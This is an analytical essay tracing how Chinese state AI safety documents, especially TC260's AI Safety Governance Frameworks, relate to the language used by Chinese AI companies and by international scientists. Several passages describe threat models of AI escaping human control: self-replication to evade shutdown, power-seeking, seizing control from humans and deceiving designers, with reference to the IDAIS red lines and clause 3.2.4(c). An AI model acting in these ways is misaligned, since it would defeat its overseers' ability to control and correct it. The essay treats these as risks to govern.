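# Chinese State Documents on AI Safety and the Language of Chinese AI Companies

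## Who issues China's AI risk documents, and how borrowing can be detected

Since 2024 the Chinese state has issued a series of documents that name and classify the dangers of artificial intelligence. The central one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised in September 2025 and September 2026 (Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0). The series also includes an official summary of an April 2025 Politburo meeting on AI, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the Action Plan), a speech by Xi Jinping, and a growing number of binding rules.

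Chinese AI companies have signed pledges and given speeches about the same dangers that state documents describe, often in similar words. The companies may be repeating what officials say, or they may have helped write the official texts. Both may also draw on a third source, such as the joint statements of Chinese and Western scientists who have met since 2023 to discuss AI risk. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know who writes which document in Beijing and how the Communist Party handles fixed wording.

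### The documents and their rank

Political standing and legal force diverge in this field. The most authoritative texts bind no company in law, while the rules that do bind companies come from regulators well below the Politburo. In descending order of political standing, the documents are these:

| Text | Who writes it | Main audience | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo summaries and Xi's speeches | The party leadership | Officials, then industry | Officials, politically |
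| Diplomatic plans | Central government | Foreign governments, the UN | Nobody |
| Regulations and mandatory standards | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other ministries | Companies | Companies, in law |
| Technical frameworks | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Standards bodies, regulators, developers | Nobody |
| Industry pledges | CAICT, a state research institute, with an industry alliance, the AIIA | Signatories and the public | Signatories, voluntarily |

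The order of diplomatic plans and regulations is debatable, since central ministries have issued both.

At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures the party's top leaders and then Xi speaks. Outsiders get only a report from Xinhua, the state news agency, not a transcript. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the April 2025 session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that Xi uses these sessions to signal his views to an industry and his preferences to the bureaucracy. Officials have good reason to pay attention, because party rules now require checks on whether policy documents agree with the leadership's authoritative decisions, including Xi's speeches, as Wang (2025) notes in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND study of party language.

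China releases its diplomatic plans at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. It released the Action Plan there in 2025. A year later the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, and other departments issued a further cooperation plan. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the state engineering centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, describes that plan as a response to UN appeals and lists its eight actions, which range from data supply to cooperation on safety governance. Such plans offer cooperation to other countries and place no duties on Chinese developers.

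Most of the detail about risk comes from TC260, a committee under the CAC. SESEC (2024), a European-funded office that follows Chinese standards, explains that the national standards administration and the industry ministry also lead TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the CAC as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. A conference agenda from SESEC (2026) lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as TC260's chairman. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of Framework 3.0, describes the usual division of labour, in which the CAC gives guidance and TC260 brings together institutes and companies to draft the text.

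The frameworks have no legal force, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares Framework 1.0 to a toolbox that prepares for more detailed rules. Such rules can follow quickly. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. TC260 opened the drafting of a standard on risk grading ten days after it released Framework 2.0. Companies may therefore have a more practical reason than political courtesy to read a framework closely, since it can help them prepare for next year's obligations.

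The frameworks' intended audience is less clear. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) states that its purpose is to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals, and TC260 provides its own English translation. But Sheehan and Singer judge that Framework 2.0 is mainly for domestic readers. The CAC released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where Chinese diplomats presented something else.

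Legal duties come from regulations and mandatory standards. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. The CAC has also proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. China Mobile leads the drafting, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), and some participants object that the technology is too immature for binding rules. China still has no general AI law, but a government spokesman promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to the engineering centre's bulletin for that week.

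The industry pledges rank lowest, and they are less independent of the state than the word "industry" suggests. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. IT之家's technology news report *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) describes Yu leading the launch of the revised Safety Commitments at WAIC in July 2025. CAICT also writes its own guidance for companies, such as *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which proposes a practical safety framework for industry. CAICT may well have written the official-sounding language in a pledge that a company signs.

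### How a set phrase spreads

The party conducts much of its business through set phrases (*tifa*, 提法), fixed wordings that stand for a decision. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) describes them as political signals and observes that even a small change in the party's vocabulary can indicate a change in its politics. Wang identifies a *tifa* by four features: party media repeat it word for word, it originates with a leader or a leading institution, it appears in party documents, and it often joins two competing goals with the instruction to pursue both.

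Leaders first argue over a phrase in internal channels. Once they agree, they publish it in speeches and party documents, and newspapers such as the *People's Daily* explain it. Lower officials then repeat it word for word in their own speeches and reports, a practice called *biaotai* (表态, "declaring one's position"). Repeating it shows their loyalty, but not necessarily that they believe it. Wang cites a local official who told a researcher that a report to superiors is not good unless it mentions their designated projects.

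In one of Wang's cases, Xi tried out several slogans in 2014 that put security on a level with economic growth, including "equal emphasis on development and security". Other leaders were slow to follow, and the party settled on a final wording, an "integrated approach to development and security", only in 2020. Chinese newspapers used that phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. Both wordings have since appeared in AI policy. The spokesman who promised an AI law in July 2026 spoke of integrating development and security, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "equal emphasis" in the opening paragraph of its principles.

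The stock description of acceptable AI, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), has also recurred over the years. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, note in the DigiChina collection that the phrase appeared in the summary of the 2018 study session on AI and that Xi used it again in 2025. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, using it in September 2026.

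Risk categories reach companies by a more technical route than slogans, which executives can pick up from a newspaper. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, describes how TC260 writes a framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to the procedures companies use to grade their own risks.

However, Wang's evidence concerns party officials, and an executive at a private firm also answers to customers and investors. It is plausible to infer that companies practise something like *biaotai*, but each case needs its own evidence.

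### Anquan, kekong and loss of control

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. CSET's English version of a draft Chinese standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, translates the word as "security" in the first half of the full title and "safety" in the second. A company that promises *anquan* may therefore mean that its model does no harm, that hackers cannot enter its servers, or both.

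*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable". It describes the AI system in the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", but the supply chain in another common phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"). DigiChina's editor explains that the second use means freedom from problematic foreign dependence. A chip maker that advertises "controllable" hardware is probably talking about American export controls.

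*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is the most troublesome of the three because it covers quite different events.

Loss of control in the operational sense means that a deployed system fails or misbehaves, as when a warehouse robot leaves its route and causes a chain of collisions. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, finds this sense in a May 2026 policy from the CAC and two ministries, which lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents.

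In the weapons sense, "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches people who could misuse it, as when an extremist group learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Framework 2.0 has an entry for "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons".

In the escape sense, an AI escapes human control, for example by copying itself to outside servers so that its operators can no longer switch it off. TC260's Framework 1.0 acknowledged that this could happen in the future. Framework 3.0 uses a separate term for this danger, "breaking away from human control" (脱离人类控制), and uses *shikong* for misbehaving agents and robots.

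English reports often lack the detail needed to tell which of these meanings is intended. On 15 September 2026, Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". Reporters had asked him about American warnings of human extinction, which suggests he meant AI escaping human control, but he then spoke of abuse and misuse by people. There is no settled definition outside China either. Apollo Research, a Western AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions and proposed three grades of its own: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

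### Five tests for borrowing

Date, distinctiveness, venue, drafting and common source each help to decide whether a company has borrowed from the state.

A company cannot have borrowed a phrase from a state text if it used the phrase first. If the state text came first, the company may still have found the phrase elsewhere, because phrases can circulate long before a leader adopts them. Xi announced the goal of a "world-class military" in 2016, but Wang shows that air force theorists had written of a "world-class air force" several years earlier, and thinks it very likely that the slogan grew out of their research. AI phrases could similarly start with engineers or company researchers.

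Much of the vocabulary of AI risk is international, so borrowing is easier to detect when the wording is distinctive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a Chinese risk classification beside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European list also includes loss of control. An executive's use of that phrase is therefore very weak evidence of borrowing from a Chinese state document. Use of the Chinese classification, which separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, is stronger evidence, and word-for-word repetition of an unusual sentence is stronger still.

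We can infer from the venue what a speaker stood to gain by using an official phrase. At WAIC, with ministers in the room, using official phrases is polite. Politeness is less of a reason to use the same phrase in a technical paper or an interview with a foreign journalist, so its use there is better evidence of the company's own habits of thought.

If a company helped draft a document and later repeats a sentence from it, the company may have written that sentence rather than borrowed it. Huawei and an Alibaba company, for example, are among the drafters of TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI.

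The last possibility is a common source. The most likely candidate is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded in October 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) lists five meetings up to April 2026, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Another candidate is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Scott Singer argues in the DigiChina collection that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" came directly from the scientists' Venice statement of 2024. He may be right, but "public good" is an old term in economics and diplomacy, so the shared wording alone does not show that Xi's phrase came from the statement.

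In an invented example that combines the tests, the founder of Company Q tells a forum in Beijing in October 2025 that developers must prevent the loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Framework 2.0, published on 15 September, contains the same words, so the timing is consistent with borrowing. Concern about AI and weapons is common worldwide, but including missiles is unusual, and so is describing leaked knowledge as a loss of control. A state institute hosts the forum, which gives the founder a reason to use official language whatever he thinks. The framework's acknowledgements do not mention Company Q, and a search of the scientists' statements finds nothing similar.

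He probably took the sentence from the framework and meant it in the sense that concerns weapons. We don't know whether he also worries about an AI that escapes human control. If Company Q's engineers had been in the drafting group, the sentence might have come from them.

### Limits of the method

Comparing wording in English is risky, even with official translations, because translators can render one Chinese word in several ways or use the same English word for different Chinese ones. TC260's English contents page for Framework 3.0 calls one category of risk "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, though the Chinese word is 衍生 in both. SESEC (2025) refers to the "AI Security Governance Framework", while TC260 itself uses "Safety".

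Wang argues that the significance of a phrase depends on where it appears, who issued it and who takes it up, none of which can be learned from its frequency within a single document. Wang therefore rejects the weight that foreign analysts gave to the number of times "security" appears in the report to the 2022 party congress, which was 91, compared with 54 in the previous report.

The record is also more complete for state bodies than for companies. State bodies publish their main texts in full, often with a translation, while an executive's remarks may survive only as a few quoted lines or a posted clip. A phrase that seems to enter a company's vocabulary in 2025 may therefore have been used there for years without being recorded.

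The absence of a phrase is even harder to interpret. Xi's push to balance development and security met quiet resistance for six years, but Wang concedes that an analyst in 2014 could not have known this with confidence. The earlier silence became apparent only in 2020, when others began repeating Xi's language widely. A company that has not used a new phrase some weeks after its release may disagree with it, be indifferent to it, or have published nothing since.

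## What officials and companies said about AI control before September 2024

When TC260 published Framework 1.0 in September 2024, Chinese officials had been calling for controllable AI for seven years, and the heads of large internet companies for at least six. Few of them had explained how an AI might escape human control. Officials began to allude to that danger in 2023, and a group of Chinese and Western scientists described it in detail in 2024. Because the word "controllable" was in use years before the framework, only more specific wording in an executive's later statements could suggest that the framework was the source.

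### Controllable AI, 2017 to 2019

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) in July 2017. In it, the cabinet warned of harm to employment, social ethics, privacy and international norms, and called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development.

The cabinet mainly used "control" to mean regulation. Its passage on oversight names employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one, but a passage on international cooperation proposes joint research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化). In Marxist writing, alienation is the process by which people come under the power of things they have made, so the drafters may have meant machines that turn against their makers. But they did not define the term, and the Chinese word can also mean a simple change of character.

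At the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in September 2018, Baidu founder Robin Li listed four ethical principles for an AI company and put "safe and controllable" (安全可控) highest. Lv (2018), in *AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC*, gives the date of the speech as 17 September. CDA数据分析师, which trains data analysts, collected it with speeches by two other well-known Chinese executives in *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018).

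Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, asked whether AI could be knowable, controllable, usable and reliable (可知、可控、可用、可靠). Under "controllable", he asked how to keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person must still answer for the decisions an AI makes. He explained the term in more detail than the cabinet had.

Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba, played down the danger of AI. He said machines would become cleverer, faster and stronger than people, but would never have values, dreams or love. He thought people should worry more about human wisdom ceasing to grow than about machine intelligence overtaking it.

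Li may well have taken his phrase from the state. The 2017 plan contains the same four characters, and Shanghai's party secretary, who had just read out a letter from Xi, was in the audience. Pony Ma's set of four terms seems more likely to be his own, although "controllable" and "reliable" both appear in the official series.

Baidu also used the vocabulary abroad. On 16 October 2018 it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by American technology companies. In its announcement, Partnership on AI (2018) reported Baidu's view that research was needed to ensure "safety and controllability". It gave Baidu's self-driving programme as an example of such work, which suggests control in the operational sense, meaning that a car does what its designers intended. Baidu had no need to please Chinese officials on this occasion, so the wording is stronger evidence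 than Li's speech in Shanghai.

Xi's Politburo study session on AI followed on 31 October. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official summary shows that he wanted officials to analyse the potential risks of AI, protect the public and national security, and keep the technology "secure, reliable, and controllable". Gao Wen of Peking University, who lectured at the session, sat on a committee advising on the 2017 plan. The phrase probably passed from the plan to the session through officials and advisers like him, rather than through Baidu or Tencent.

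On 10 March 2019 Baidu's CEO Robin Li, who was also a national political adviser, called for government-led research on AI ethics, as Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reports. Three months later a national committee of experts on AI governance published eight principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), among them "safe and controllable". The English text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) uses the phrase "safety, reliability and controllability". Li could claim to have asked for something like this, but the 2017 plan had already called for ethical norms, and the committee had made drafting the principles a priority for the year. The committee also invited suggestions online, so companies could contribute.

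### "Always under human control"

The same committee adopted stronger wording two years later. Its ethical norms of 25 September 2021, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), include a duty to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). A state body was using the phrase almost three years before Framework 1.0.

The surrounding text is mostly about the rights of people who use AI. They may decline a service, and they may withdraw from an interaction or halt a system's operation at any time. Suppliers must be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system when something goes wrong. These provisions apply equally well to a faulty product and to an AI that resists being switched off, but the committee did not describe the second case. The committee also told those working with AI neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial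 Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the norms contain no penalties or means of enforcement.

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council that the effects of AI might exceed the limits of human understanding, and compared the technology to a runaway wild horse. He said governments had to prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". The full text of the speech is in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023). The state broadcaster CGTN highlighted the horse and the stop button in its report (CGTN, 2023).

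Zhang came closer than the committee had to describing an AI escaping human control, but he did not say how that would happen. He mentioned killing by autonomous machines, a concern about weapons that select their own targets, in the same sentence as risks beyond human control. The stop button resembles the right to halt a system in the 2021 norms. Foreign or scientific influence is also possible, because the Council had just heard from Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic. Zhang thanked both, but he was probably reading a text prepared beforehand.

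Zhang also said that leading technology firms should avoid developing or using risky technologies that could have serious negative consequences. The 2021 norms had already directed developers not to carry out research that violates ethics, but his standard was based on the harm a technology might do.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) requires research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese wording is identical to that of the 2021 norms. The Initiative then calls for trustworthy technology that people can review, monitor and trace, qualities that all appear in a longer list in the norms. Its drafters almost certainly worked from the norms, but they turned a general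 ethical duty into one for developers and presented it to the world as China's position.

*AI for good*, a commentary from Asia News Network, mistakenly connects the Initiative with the stop button, an image that comes from Zhang and does not appear in the Initiative. The commentary also says the Initiative echoes an article by 24 AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the experts published it on 24 October, six days after Xi's announcement. Chinese officials may have known the scientists' views from elsewhere, but they cannot have taken them from the published article.

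SESEC reports that at a TC260 meeting in early November 2023, Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for standards. Ten months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* opened by stating that its purpose was to implement the Initiative.

In the same week, China joined the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* presents China's participation as a way to give developing countries a voice. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, distinguishes intentional misuse of AI from unintended problems of control.

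Two documents from July 2024 added little on this point. The Shanghai Declaration, which Chinese officials issued at WAIC on 4 July, used the familiar terms safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. Two weeks later, the party's Central Committee resolved at its Third Plenum to establish a system for supervising AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The resolution carried more political weight than anything TC260 could issue and gave regulators a mandate, but it did not define the danger. The commitment appeared in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines and biosecurity.

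### The scientists' red lines and Zhipu's promise

The most precise language before Framework 1.0 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of its founders, Zhang Ya-Qin, is a former president of Baidu. He had moved to Tsinghua University before the first meeting, and Tsinghua AIR lists him as its founding dean. His participation shows that someone with long industry experience took the danger seriously, but it does not commit Baidu to anything.

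The participants met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross:

- **Replication or improvement:** copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power-seeking:** acting to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** substantially helping someone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
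- **Cyberattacks:** carrying out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- **Deception:** consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The lines on replication, power-seeking and deception concern loss of control in the sense of an AI escaping human control, and they describe behaviour an engineer could try to test for. None of the Chinese state texts from 2017 to July 2024 discussed above contains a comparable list. The line on weapons overlaps with official worries about terrorists, which also appear in the Initiative. References to self-replication and power-seeking in later documents are therefore much better signs of borrowing from the scientists than the word "controllable". If an official or an executive uses these terms after March 2024, the scientists are a more likely source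 than the earlier Chinese norms.

Two months later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu, a Beijing start-up with roots at Tsinghua, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It was the only company from mainland China among the first sixteen signatories. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

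Zhipu was very unlikely to have been echoing Beijing here. Zhang Jun had urged companies to avoid dangerous technologies, but neither he nor the Initiative had called on them to set thresholds in advance. The British and South Korean governments brokered the text, and Zhipu signed it alongside OpenAI, Google and others. Its signature is evidence that it accepted an international formula, but weaker evidence of how its own staff thought about loss of control. The commitment was voluntary, and other Chinese companies did not sign a domestic one until seven months later.

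### The Alibaba–Tsinghua paper

In mid-2024 staff at Alibaba and at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a long paper on a "Chinese approach" to governing AI (Gu, Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024). They circulated the draft for comment without a date, but they describe a United Nations resolution of July 2024 and expect the final report of a UN advisory body "this September". That report appeared on 19 September, so they were writing between early July and mid-September. They do not mention Framework 1.0, which suggests that they finished before its release on 9 September.

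The paper divides the technical risks of frontier AI into loss of control (失控) and misuse (滥用). It attributes loss of control to technical defects in a system's development, design, deployment or use. Gu and colleagues give the examples of driverless cars, robots and other machines that contain large models. People do not fully understand these models, so when one acts on the physical world, its failures may be impossible to predict or trace, and the results could be systemic or catastrophic. Misuse includes careless operation, but Gu and colleagues are mainly concerned about misuse by armed forces, terrorists and extremist groups.

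Gu and colleagues therefore use "loss of control" in the operational sense, but on a large scale, to mean that a machine fails badly and nobody can work out why. This does not require an AI that seeks power or evades its operators. The pair resembles the division in the Bletchley Declaration, and they discuss the Bletchley and Seoul summits elsewhere in the paper.

Gu and colleagues offer two more ways of sorting risks in a table of open questions. One separates threats to human survival from ordinary risks. The other separates the risks of an AI system itself from risks that the system makes possible for others, which is close to the division between inherent and application risks in Framework 1.0. If the dating is right, a company and a university had written down a similar scheme before TC260 published its own. Both could have taken it from earlier work, since Gu and colleagues present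 it as one of several ways to classify risks and don't claim it as their own.

The paper also shows how closely state, company and scientific sources were connected by then. Gu and colleagues repeat the line that AI must always remain under human control and correctly attribute it to the 2021 norms. They mention that leading experts have tried to draw red lines, and give deception as an example. Their bibliography includes an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks by Bengio, Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others. Xue heads the Tsinghua institute and chaired the expert committee behind the norms. The committee's wording could therefore reach an Alibaba paper without anyone at the company copying it from a government website.

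Alibaba's commercial interests are easier to see in the recommendations. Gu and colleagues warn that over-optimism about AI can lead regulators to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived. They argue that only those who develop and apply generative AI can perceive its risks directly, and note that industry produced 108 new foundation models in 2023 while universities produced 28. They also propose an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. But they conclude that failing to develop AI is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk. Jack Ma had dismissed the danger from AI in 2018 by pointing to what machines lack, whereas his former company now took it seriously enough to classify.

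### The order in which the phrases appeared

On record, the state used both stock phrases before the companies did. It called for controllable AI fourteen months before Robin Li did, and its formula about human control was nearly three years old when Gu and colleagues quoted it. An engineer or executive may have used either phrase earlier without it being recorded. Scientists discussed specific dangerous behaviour, such as self-replication and power-seeking, before either the state or the companies did.

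| Date | Speaker or text | Wording | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | AI development in general |
| September 2018 | Robin Li, Baidu | "Safe and controllable" | A company's highest ethical principle |
| September 2018 | Pony Ma, Tencent | "Controllable" | Harm to people and responsibility for decisions |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Public interests and national security |
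| June 2019 | National expert committee | "Safe and controllable" | One of eight governance principles |
| September 2021 | National expert committee | "Always under human control" | The right to refuse, leave or halt a system |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun | "Risks beyond human control", "stop button" | AI in general, including autonomous weapons |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "Always remains under human control" | A duty of developers |
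| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Red lines | Replication, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks, deception |
| May 2024 | Zhipu, with other companies | Thresholds for intolerable risk | When to stop developing or deploying a model |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | A system for supervising AI safety | A mandate for regulators |
| July to September 2024 | Alibaba and Tsinghua | "Loss of control" | Technical failure, above all in physical machines |

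## The first AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). In earlier texts, Chinese authorities had asked for controllable AI but written little about how it might go wrong. Framework 1.0 lists 26 risks, each with a response, so it provides far more wording to look for in what companies later signed and said.

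### Two branches and 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) sorts risks by source. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come from how people use it. Each category has thirteen entries.

| Branch | Group | Listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
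| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection and use; improper content and poisoning; unregulated annotation; leakage |
| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply chain |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful information and content; confused facts, misled users and bypassed authentication; leaks through improper use; cyberattacks; flaws passed on when developers reuse a model |
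| Application | Real-world | Threats to economic and social security; crime; misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; challenges to the traditional social order; AI becoming uncontrollable in the future |

Version 1.0 lists only two types of risk, as the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), confirms. The committee added a third in 2025, but some commentary wrongly attributes all three to version 1.0.

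Unreliable output, a model and algorithm risk, means hallucination, as when a model invents a court ruling and presents it as fact. Poisoning, a data risk, means an attacker plants false or misleading examples in the training material. TC260 explains that this can make the model less accurate and disturb its probability distribution, the relative likelihoods from which it produces its output. The systems group covers the tools and hardware around a model. For example, a programming toolkit may contain a backdoor, a hidden way in that an attacker can use once the AI is running.

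Among the application risks, the cyberspace category includes realistic fake videos of a customer's face that get past a bank's facial recognition. The real-world category covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and the risk here is that AI helps non-experts design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The cognitive risks include "information cocoons", which form when a service learns a person's preferences and shows them little else. The ethical risks include AI changing views on employment, fertility and education and so unsettling the social order. Sheehan and Singer call this reference to labour brief and ambiguous, and the clause contains no claim that anyone will lose a job.

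Some harms appear in both branches. Discrimination is an inherent risk when it comes from a biased dataset, and an ethical risk when someone uses AI to profile a group and treat its members worse. Data leakage is an inherent risk when a developer handles data badly, and a cyberspace risk when an office worker pastes trade secrets into a chatbot. The division therefore depends mainly on whether the people who build a system or the people who use it should act.

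The framework does not rank the risks it lists. An AI trying to take control from humans has the same formal status as sloppy labelling of training data, so a company could adopt the whole list without saying which risks it considers urgent. DLA Piper contrasts this lack of ranking with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, and sets different rules for each.

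### Where loss of control stands

The phrase "loss of control" occurs only once in the English text, in clause 3.2.2(a), where it has the operational sense. TC260 lists it alongside hallucinations, declining performance and service interruptions, in a passage about finance, energy, traffic, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The clause gives improper use and external attacks as the causes. It would cover a driverless taxi that leaves the road after a hacker tampers with its software, but not an AI that pursues its own aims.

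Clause 3.2.4(c), the last of the framework's 26 risk entries, covers escape from human control. In a single sentence, it describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from people. It is the only entry whose heading places the risk "in the future". The framework also lists the danger of AI spreading weapons knowledge, but under misuse. TC260 began to call that danger a loss of control only in 2025.

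The difference between the two clauses resembles one that Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, draws in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li finds no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing and separates two dimensions of the term. In the first, a system stops following its rules or its operators' intentions. In the second, people lose the ability to manage the system. Clause 3.2.2(a) mostly concerns the first. Clause 3.2.4(c) goes beyond both, since the AI it describes also competes with people for control.

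This clause is oddly placed among the risks of application, because an AI that seeks power for itself sounds like a flaw in the technology and could be dangerous even if nobody misused it. The drafters may have followed habit, since officials were used to discussing human control as a matter of ethics. In January 2021 the same committee had issued guidelines on the "ethical security risks" of AI, which SESEC expected to help keep the technology safe and controllable. The national expert committee's norms of September 2021, which introduced the phrase "always under human control", were also a text on ethics. The clause's placement is therefore weak evidence that the drafters took the danger lightly.

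### How close the clause is to the scientists' red lines

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had agreed on a set of red lines in Beijing six months earlier. The table compares each part of clause 3.2.4(c) with the closest wording in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Clause 3.2.4(c) | Nearest wording in the scientists' statement | Match |
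|---|---|---|
| "autonomously acquiring external resources" | No AI should act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Partial |
| "conducting self-replication" | No AI should be able to "copy or improve itself" without human approval and help | Close |
| "become self-aware" | Nothing | None |
| "seeking for external power" | The line headed "Power Seeking" | Close |
| "attempting to seize control from humans" | The preamble mentions risks from "loss of control" | Loose |

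The framework's references to replication and power-seeking are the best evidence of a link, because the earlier state texts mention neither. Six months would have been enough time for the ideas to reach a standards committee.

But if the drafters had the statement in front of them, they left out a good deal of it. Clause 3.2.4(c) does not mention an AI that improves itself, which IDAIS put in the same line as replication. The clause also omits deception, which the scientists gave its own line. Deception matters because an AI that can hide its abilities from its designers may pass any test for the other dangers. The framework covers weapons and cyberattacks elsewhere, but there TC260 is concerned with people who use AI to attack others, while the scientists' line on cyberattacks concerns an AI that carries them out on its own.

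The drafters also added self-awareness, which is an inner state with no agreed test, whereas the red lines describe behaviour. They must have found the idea elsewhere or supplied it themselves. It remains in the 2025 version, whose Chinese wording, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS, has the same five elements in the same order.

Other sources could account for the rest of the clause. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024) warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. Tsinghua University published a full Chinese translation of the article, which the Alibaba–Tsinghua paper also cites. The article and the red lines share several authors, so it would be hard to tell which had influenced a drafter in Beijing. Researchers outside China had also been writing for years about AI systems that copy themselves and gather resources.

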